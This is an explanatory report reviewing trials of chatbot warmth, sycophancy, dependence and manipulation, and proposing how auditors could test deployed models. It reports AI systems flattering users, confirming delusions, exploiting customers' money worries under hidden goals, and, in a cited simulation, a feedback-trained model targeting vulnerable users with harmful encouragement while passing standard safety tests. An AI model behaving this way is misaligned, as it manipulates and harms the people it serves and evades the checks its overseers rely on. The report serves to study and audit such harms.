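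In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later listed less sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5, which came out that August. Some users found the new model cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to make the chatbot warmer, whether or not warmth was good for users.

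### Turning warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people over a month by varying how strongly it tried to build a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest version was formal and impersonal.

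The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activity to strengthen one trait. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, the researchers' software added a multiple of v to the model's own numbers:

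adjusted activity = original activity + λ × v

To find v, they used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cold, relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. They left the model itself, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged. The trial used five strengths (λ): −1 and −0.5 made the chatbot colder, 0 had no effect, and 0.5 and 1 made it warmer.

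Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Chatbots given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In a preliminary study of 297 people, a higher λ made the chatbot seem steadily more relationship-seeking and hardly less coherent. Its scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed within the range the trial used. However, sycophancy on the researchers' tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of several friendly behaviors, including agreeing with the user, and can't show which of them mattered.

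Of the 3,534 British adults who took part, 2,028 signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it in a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to a topic (personal matters or British politics), and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. The main comparison was between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, and it left out the unsteered version because participants could have talked it into another style.

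The researchers tested five strengths of warmth, which let them plot a dose-response curve showing how each outcome changed as the warmth increased. People found the chatbot most engaging at a strength of 0.5, and their attachment to it and interest in future AI companionship also peaked there. At full strength, the warmth seems to have put some people off. A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would not have shown this peak.

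The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's chatbot at a strength of 0.28, which puts many commercial models somewhat below the peak. A company that made its chatbot a little warmer with each update and kept every change that users liked would probably end up near the strength at which people became most attached. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the curve comes from five versions of one model.

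### Liking it less and wanting it more

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. People found the two versions equally helpful. A developer who chose between them after one conversation would have overestimated how much users would prefer the warm version a month later.

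Attachment did not fade in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated their separation distress, or how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions. By the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking future AI companionship (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). In the one-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

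The researchers tried to check these reports against behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, but the rate did not differ significantly between the warm and cold groups, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. The evidence that warmth increased attachment therefore comes mainly from what participants reported feeling.

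The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which excludes an average effect as large as the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook in 2020. With about 800 people in each group, the interval would have been about twice as wide without adjustment for their answers before the trial. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, both groups talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether doing so was itself harmful.

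People assigned to personal conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than directly causing harm, because people who discussed politics for a month felt better than people who had only one session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or one-session study, so this difference may have other causes. The random assignment of topics shows only that discussing politics was better for emotional health than personal conversations, not whether either was better than using no chatbot.

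Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. They classified a participant as showing signs of dependency if daily ratings of how likable and engaging the chatbot was trended down while weekly ratings of separation distress trended up. About 23% of participants met this definition. The share was about 4.3 percentage points higher among people who got a warm version than among those who got a cold one, or about one more person in every 23. The published odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25% for the warm version and 21% for the cold one.

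This is weaker evidence than the trial's results for engagingness and distress. The classification depends only on the direction of the two trends, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed. The distress trend comes from only four ratings per person, and distress rose mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

The test was also one-sided, so it looked only for an increase in dependency with the warm versions. This is reasonable if researchers have predicted the direction, but it halves the p-value. The published figure was 0.025, so a conventional two-sided test would give about 0.05, which is the usual threshold. The data are compatible with one extra case in every 12 people or with almost none. The contrast was stronger between people who had personal conversations with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one. In that comparison,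 there was one extra case for every 11 people, with a p-value of 0.002.

### Surer of being right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models' replies with people's and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average.

That average covers very different requests. When users asked for general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal quarrels, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. These gaps seem to be in percentage points, since the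 human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Individual readers would surely have sided with some of the writers, so the models differ from a typical reader by less than 51 points.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels, taken from Reddit posts where other users had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions over eight exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers on seven-point scales were with the sycophantic replies, with 95% intervals for the main outcomes.

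| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
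| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic replies higher even though these replies made them less willing to apologize or change. OpenAI's tests could not detect this conflict between approval and welfare. All the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where people discussed a real conflict, perhaps because they knew more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one. The third experiment is therefore a better guide to ordinary use.

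Neither a friendlier tone nor the supposed source of the advice changed these effects much. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

### Compared with what?

All three experiments compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the user's actions. The difference between the groups could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, and a disapproving chatbot could have talked them into apologies they did not owe.

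Adding a group with no chatbot can change a trial's conclusion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans make ten decisions each, such as how much money to save or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

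The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 SD compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic version, with 77% supporting arguments, had almost no effect (0.03 SD closer). Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

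The ordinary chatbot made people's choices less extreme, and the extra sycophancy removed most of that effect. A comparison of the two chatbots alone would have shown only that extra sycophancy moved people 0.18 SD further apart. Readers could easily have concluded that people make more extreme choices with a sycophantic chatbot's advice than they do alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot had a moderating effect because it gave people useful information along with the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate than people who decided alone.

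This doesn't refute the findings on personal conflicts, because people have less to justify when they decide how much to save than when they have hurt a friend. The two studies also made different comparisons when testing whether users like sycophancy, which could explain why their results seem to disagree. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's slightly preferred an ordinary amount of flattery to a larger one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again. Both results would make sense if approval peaks at a moderate level of sycophancy, as it did for warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

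### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. They made the neutral version by having the language model remove any validating phrases from each reply in a second pass. Other participants used a chatbot that challenged their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which validation might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

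Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but those who used the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference than those who used the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ significantly.

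These effects are modest, and the trial was barely large enough to detect them. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 340 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.21 SD. Both estimates may therefore be somewhat too high, and the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD on well-being. The researchers had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the other three, which were how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility and how favorably they compared themselves with the average person.

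The researchers think people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did, with much less effort. A one-conversation experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort (0.18 SD) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. But nobody randomly varied how well understood people felt during the three weeks, so this remains a hypothesis.

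The team also tested whether flattery turns people against the other person in a conflict. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This gives some reason to think that criticism, as well as flattery, produced the large differences that Cheng and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect because the questions in the two experiments differed.

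When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, and warmth quickly lost its appeal in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so the result might be different after a month.

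### One conversation or one month

An experiment with a single conversation can show that a chatbot's behavior changes people's judgment. Such an experiment is cheap, and the effect is easy to detect because researchers ask about the same problem the person has just discussed. With 800 people, Cheng and colleagues could measure the effect on beliefs about a real conflict quite precisely, but they could not tell whether anyone acted differently. A person who sees no need to apologize right after the conversation may change their mind the next morning or after talking to a friend.

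A month-long trial can show whether an effect lasts, fades or grows, and whether it spreads to other parts of a person's life. But researchers usually measure the outcome with general questions about mood or relationships, and other events during the month also affect the answers. A single piece of bad advice might end a friendship without noticeably changing the average depression score of several hundred people. So although Kirk and colleagues' trial found no effect on emotional health, the chatbot could still have led some people to make worse decisions.

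Measuring approval for longer would solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI gives more weight to long-term satisfaction, as it promised, its tests should detect when users tire of flattery. But people can keep wanting a chatbot that doesn't benefit them. After a month with a warm version, Kirk and colleagues' participants were more interested in AI companionship, but their emotional health was no better than that of people who had used a cold one. Daily return visits, which also looked good in OpenAI's tests, also don't show whether a chatbot benefits its users.

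People's opinion of a chatbot is also a poor measure of its influence on them, so an auditor who sees only trust ratings might misjudge whether a warning works. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about real conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot and reduced interest in using it again by 0.15 SD. It did not significantly change how sure people were of being in the right (−0.08 SD, interval −0.19 to 0.03), although a modest reduction remains possible.

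Better experiments on decision-making may be coming. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that distinguishes a flattering tone from factual answers that shift toward what the user already believes. The researchers plan to vary both in a chatbot's answers and measure the quality of people's decisions. If they vary the two separately, the results could show whether a company could remove the harm while keeping the friendly tone.

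For personal conflicts, researchers could survey the same people again a month after the conversation to see how their immediate intentions related to what happened later. The survey could ask whether participants had apologized and whether they were still in touch with the other person. With permission, researchers could also ask the other person, who would not know which chatbot had given the advice.

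## Which harms these designs would detect in a deployed AI model, and which they would miss

An auditor who suspects that a chatbot harms its users could pay some of them to stop using it. The auditor could also compare the chatbot with a version the company had not tuned for engagement or approval, change a single behavior such as flattery, or ask nonusers to start using it. Researchers have tried all four designs on feeds or chatbots.

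| Design | Question it answers | Smallest effect found | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the product | What changes when people go without it for a few weeks? | 0.04 SD (emotional state, Instagram) | Effects that remain after people stop |
| Switching the algorithm | What does the company's tuning do, compared with a simpler version? | 0.08 SD (views on the Trump investigations, X) | Which feature of the algorithm is responsible |
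| Changing one behavior | What does that behavior do? | 0.03 SD (polarization, re-ranked feeds); for a chatbot, 2.5 points out of 100 (comfort with sharing personal information) | Harm that both versions cause |
| Assigning use | What happens to people who start because someone asked them to? | 0.06 SD (emotional health, personal versus political conversations) | People who would use it anyway |

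Each of these effects was statistically significant on its own, but the Instagram effect was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. The differences between the rows mostly reflect how many people the researchers could recruit. For example, Fréget and colleagues' trial of about 12,000 French adults was large enough to make a difference of about 0.04 SD statistically significant. But some serious harms would barely change an average, and a larger sample can't reveal harm to people who weren't in the study or harm that its outcomes didn't measure.

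### Harm to a small minority

A chatbot trained to win users' approval could learn to treat a few users badly and everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behavior in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. Some of these users told the model, which was acting as a therapist, that they felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In one version, 98% of them rewarded sound advice and 2% rewarded encouragement to give in.

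The model learned to encourage the 2% of users who rewarded encouragement and kept giving the others sound advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in the users' backgrounds, such as signs that they depended on the therapist. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. In another version, where all the users rewarded encouragement, adding safety examples to training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice.

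The simulation involved no real people, and the researchers decided which users would reward bad advice. It therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeting, but not that any company's chatbot does it. Later evidence from a real product is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

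In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when Claude risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Training on these ratings alone could make the problem worse. But Anthropic also trains Claude with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. When Sharma and colleagues used one to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit such behavior, the share of harmful replies changed little.

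If a chatbot harms 2% of its users by 0.5 SD and has no effect on the rest, the average harm is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD. Detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group, or 314,000 in all, by the rule of 15.7 / d². The 2020 Facebook deactivation experiment had fewer than 20,000. If the chatbot harmed only one user in 300 by the same amount, an experiment would need more than 5.6 million people per group.

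An auditor who can identify the vulnerable users beforehand needs far fewer participants. Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD among them requires 63 people per group (15.7 / 0.25). If 2% of users are vulnerable, the auditor would have to screen about 6,300 people to fill both groups.

No screening questionnaire would be that accurate. Suppose it finds 80% of the vulnerable users but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 6.5% of everyone screened, and only a quarter of those flagged would be vulnerable. The average harm among flagged users would be about 0.12 SD. Detecting that would require about 1,040 people per group, which means screening about 32,000. That is still a tenth of the number needed without screening.

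An auditor who doesn't know which trait makes people vulnerable could search the results for a subgroup that fared badly. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how companion chatbots reply to vulnerable users, made 518 subgroup comparisons, and only five differences remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 518 tests, detecting a difference of the same size then takes nearly three times as many people in each subgroup.

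Researchers also tend to exclude the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing. A null result from such a sample is weak evidence about the people who were excluded.

Scripted users avoid that problem. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes tests in which personas in crisis, such as an elderly widow, talked to chatbots. On companion apps, the share of conversations with at least five red flags ranged from 30% to 100% across personas, and from 70% to 100% for personas who had reached the planning stage of a crisis. Results for general-purpose chatbots varied widely. These tests show how a chatbot behaves toward vulnerable people but not how much it harms them.

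Changing one behavior is usually the best of the four designs for measuring that harm. Taking away the whole chatbot also takes away its benefits, and that loss could mask the harm, even within the vulnerable group. Assigning people to use the chatbot is hard to justify ethically when the auditor already suspects that it endangers them.

### Harm that remains after people stop

As the X experiment suggests, removing a product reveals only the effects that wear off during the study. Such a study could miss a chatbot's lasting effect on skills. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* mentions a field experiment in which high school students had access to GPT while learning. Their quantitative reasoning scores were nearly 20% lower when researchers later tested them without AI.

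A deactivation experiment could make a loss of skill look like a benefit. Suppose that a year with a chatbot lowers students' unaided math scores by 0.3 SD, but that having it at hand raises their scores by 0.4 SD. If an auditor takes it away for a month, scores will fall by 0.4 SD and the chatbot will look helpful. That is a correct estimate of how much it helps from day to day, but it misses that the students' unaided scores would be 0.3 SD higher if they had never used the chatbot.

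Switching the tuning off or changing one behavior has the same limitation when the participants are established users. Giving the chatbot to some new users and not others can detect a loss of skill if the auditor later tests both groups without it, but a trial of a few weeks would miss a loss that takes a year to develop.

### Harm through other people

Most of these experiments assign individuals to conditions and record how those individuals say they are doing, so they miss harm to anyone else. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It also wrote breakup messages for users to send. If a participant follows such advice and feels better, the trial would record an improvement, regardless of what happens to the partner.

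Interference can hide harm to the participants too. If many people confide in chatbots instead of calling friends, everyone gets fewer calls, including people who have never used a chatbot. Both groups in a trial would become lonelier, and comparing them would not reveal this shared increase in loneliness.

Bursztyn and colleagues measured how much this can matter for social media. They asked college students how much money they would need to stop using TikTok or Instagram on their own for four weeks. They then asked what each student would pay, or need to receive, to have all participating students at the university stop together.

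| Average per active user, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

In their model, the price of leaving a platform by oneself equals the value of the platform's existence minus the value of being a non-user while others stay. For the average TikTok user, that price is $55 and the platform's existence is worth −$24, so being left out must be worth −$79. Being left out of Instagram is worth −$53. A deactivation experiment puts everyone it pays to leave in this position, so it can make a platform look better for its users than it is.

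Students who answered the same questions about map apps put a positive value on the apps' existence, so a general dislike of phones doesn't explain the result. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes fear of missing out as a key reason students use platforms they would rather did not exist. But the students answered before anyone had left as a group, so the figures measure expectations. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and the main analysis covered 371 and 235 of them respectively. Those who refused probably valued the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

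AI seems to create similar pressure. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents how much they would pay for an AI subscription for their teenager (*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*). The amount rose steeply with the share of other teenagers who used AI. Information about the risks changed parents' attitudes but not what they would pay, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026). If an auditor took AI away from a few students in each class, those students might fall behind their classmates. AI would then look beneficial even if the whole class would learn more without it.

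Researchers can sometimes directly test for effects on people other than the user. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot, which led to fewer prescriptions and more tests. Among patients without access, outcomes did not differ between those whose doctors had also treated patients with access and those whose doctors had not. However, only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so doctors may have met too few users to change how they treated anyone else.

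### Outcomes nobody measured

None of the four designs can detect an effect on something the researchers did not record. X's algorithm changed people's views on current issues but had no detectable effect on polarization, so a study that measured only polarization would have found no political effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot did no detectable harm to emotional health compared with a cold one. But people came to see the warm chatbot more as a friend than a tool, and after a month of conversations they had changed their beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

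Measuring beliefs can also give different results from measuring actions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India consider a policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some discussed it with a Google model that had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favored one side. In the health task, the model affected which supplement people preferred, but did not significantly affect whether they would give up part of their bonus to try it. In the finance task, it changed both people's choices and their willingness to stake money on them.

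An auditor can measure more outcomes, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm, and no list of outcomes is complete. Reading a sample of conversations first would at least suggest what to measure.

### When influence is manipulation

Random assignment can establish that a chatbot changed people's beliefs or mood, but not whether it manipulated them by exploiting a weakness in their judgment. A chatbot that explains the evidence on vaccines well will change some people's minds, and one that tells someone a hard truth may leave them sadder, but neither is manipulating anyone.

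In the Google study's policy task, the version of the model that used manipulative tactics more often was not significantly better at changing opinions. The researchers gave two versions the same hidden goal, but told one to use tactics such as guilt and fear and the other not to deceive people. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did. In finance, however, the version told to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing leanings. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often it changes minds.

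Accuracy is one way to tell harmful influence from helpful influence. Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. In emotional dilemmas, 42.3% of responses shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative adviser that had a hidden goal, compared with 12.8% after a conversation with a neutral adviser. Yet 86.4% of people found the manipulative adviser helpful, about the same as the 87.1% who found the neutral one helpful.

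Most personal decisions have no option that everyone would call correct, so an auditor could ask people beforehand what they want and check whether the chatbot moves them away from it. This test fits the definition in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which treats predictable steering away from a user's stated or reasonably inferred interests as manipulative. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a chatbot is manipulative, because an honest adviser can be wrong and a manipulative one can frighten people into believing something true.

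Researchers can also test whether people still endorse the influence later. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 trial of personalized language models, included regret among its planned outcomes. Sharma and colleagues found that some people sent messages Claude had written for them and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, kept believing it. Users also gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average.

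If a user doesn't regret a choice that a chatbot influenced, that may only mean the influence worked. Asking whether the user endorses the influence gives better evidence if the auditor first explains what the chatbot did and why, because manipulation is influence that a person would reject if they understood it. People also regret following honest advice that turns out badly, so regret doesn't prove manipulation.

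The most direct evidence of exploitation is a chatbot that pushes harder when someone reveals a weakness. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 15 models acting as customer service assistants. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other one. They also sent the customer's message in two versions, one saying money was extremely tight and one saying it was not an issue.

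They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option. Their measure of targeting was

(rate with the goal − rate without it, vulnerable customers) − (rate with the goal − rate without it, other customers).

For example, if the goal raised the rate from 5% to 20% for customers short of money and from 4% to 9% for the others, targeting would be 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. Across nine open models, measured targeting was 10.4 points for financial strain (95% interval 8.3 to 12.4) and 6.7 for distress (5.2 to 8.2). It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so the models did not target every weakness.

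A good adviser might also give different advice to someone short of money, so a difference alone does not show harm. Jiang and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the promoted option was always one the model would not normally recommend. But the model's goal came from written instructions, not from training on users' approval, and no real customers took part. An auditor looking for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues simulated would have to send such pairs to a model without a hidden instruction and check whether its advice was worse for vulnerable users.

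Software that screens conversations for exploitation tends to miss kinds it wasn't trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on replies involving three vulnerabilities and tested them on a fourth. The detectors ranked an exploitative reply above a non-exploitative sales reply 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four vulnerabilities did so 84% of the time.

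We would have strong evidence that a chatbot manipulates people if it moved them away from their stated goals, mainly when they revealed a weakness, and if they rejected its influence once they learned how it worked. Only measuring the change in their decisions requires a field experiment with random assignment.

### Are chatbots too different from feeds?

One objection is that feed experiments are a poor model for studying harm from chatbots. A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, so researchers can say what they changed, such as the number of hostile posts. A chatbot instead writes new replies shaped by each person's questions. One person may use it to fix code while another uses the same version to get through a divorce.

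An average across all uses of an AI model may reflect few users' experience, because the risk varies with the use. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried that risk.

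Results for one chatbot may not even apply to another. GPT-4.1-mini exploited customers' money worries in the customer service tests, while GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who were not. People's responses also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. If results transfer poorly between chatbots, results from Facebook should transfer to chatbots even less well.

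This is a good argument against applying social media effect sizes to chatbots, since the effect of leaving Facebook is almost no help in estimating how much a chatbot changes anyone's mood. But random assignment makes groups comparable whatever the product is, and chatbot trials have already used all four designs. Chai's trial, which turned engagement tuning on and off, measured only engagement. An auditor can also limit a trial to one kind of use, such as relationship advice, so that the average describes an actual group of users.

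The incentives for chatbots and social media feeds are also similar. Williams and colleagues point out that companies commonly train recommender systems, the software behind feeds, by releasing them, collecting users' reactions and retraining. Chatbot developers can do the same with thumbs-up clicks. But developers also train for accuracy and safety, so an auditor can't assume that training for approval outweighs these.

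Chatbots are easier to test than feeds in one respect. An auditor can send a chatbot the same message thousands of times, changing only one sentence. A feed is much harder to reproduce because it depends on whom a person has followed for years and what those people posted that day.

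## How an auditor could run an experiment on a deployed model

Suppose a company has a new version of its chatbot that users like better than the old one. An outside auditor suspects that the new version makes people more dependent on it and more certain of false beliefs. The company has agreed to let the auditor decide which users get which version for a while. Researchers and companies have already used nearly every part of such an audit.

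### Which versions to compare

Comparing the new version with the old one answers the auditor's question but doesn't show what to fix. The auditor therefore adds a third group, which gets the new version with one suspected behavior removed. Engineers adjust the model so that it stops endorsing claims without good evidence, and check that they have changed little else. If the new version makes people surer of false beliefs and the adjusted version doesn't, those endorsements are probably the cause.

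A fourth group with no chatbot would show whether even the old version does harm, but the auditor would have to pay those people to stay off rival products too. The auditor leaves this group out, so the audit can't show whether the chatbot is good for people overall.

### Users, households or regions

Assigning individual users gives the most precise result for a given number of participants. The auditor first sorts users into blocks by how heavily they use the chatbot and how long they have had an account, then randomizes within each block so that the groups are similar on two traits that may affect how people respond. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* used this method.

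But interference is a problem if a couple shares an account, or if one of them repeats the chatbot's false claims at dinner. Assigning whole groups of people reduces it but, as *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) points out, it substantially reduces statistical power. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of participants in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For households of two with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.3. For regions with 1,000 participants each, a correlation of only 0.01 makes it almost 11. Assigning regions is worth that price only if the harm spreads through schools, workplaces or friends, and even then it fails if people's closest contacts are online and live elsewhere. In this audit, everyone in a household gets the same version, but the auditor surveys only one adult in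 each, which avoids the extra cost.

The auditor runs separate trials with existing and new users. Existing users have already spent months with the old version, and X's feed experiment suggests that such people can respond differently from newcomers. New users have to answer the first survey before their first conversation. The auditor samples existing users from the full list of accounts, because recruiting whoever opens the app in a given week would bring in too many heavy users.

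### How long to run it

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Companies typically run tests for three days to three months. The experts mostly agreed that a short test correctly shows the direction of the long-run effect. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

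However, exceptions are more common when companies change the quality of what users see. Facebook once removed some safeguards against clickbait and similar content from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Effects can also fade quickly. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users per group in which an early effect was no longer significant by the end of the third week.

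These tests measured product use. No comparable record exists for dependence or false beliefs, so the auditor can't assume that a two-week result would last. A six-month experiment is a compromise between catching slow effects and getting an answer while the product is still available. Participants answer surveys at the start and after one, three and six months. Everyone then moves to the same version and answers a final survey a month later, which shows whether any difference between the groups remains.

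The versions should stay the same throughout, so that the result applies to an identifiable product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. The company will still need to repair security holes, so the auditor lets it do so in all groups at once and records the dates.

### Keeping some users on the old version

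The users who keep the old version are a long-run holdout group. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that courts require a broader "universal holdout" from social media companies that lose or settle lawsuits over harm to children. Some users would get no product updates at all, typically for six or twelve months. KGI's *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group on recommender systems, calls for continuous holdouts of at least 12 months, with public results and an independent audit. If a universal holdout revealed harm, it couldn't show which update caused the harm.

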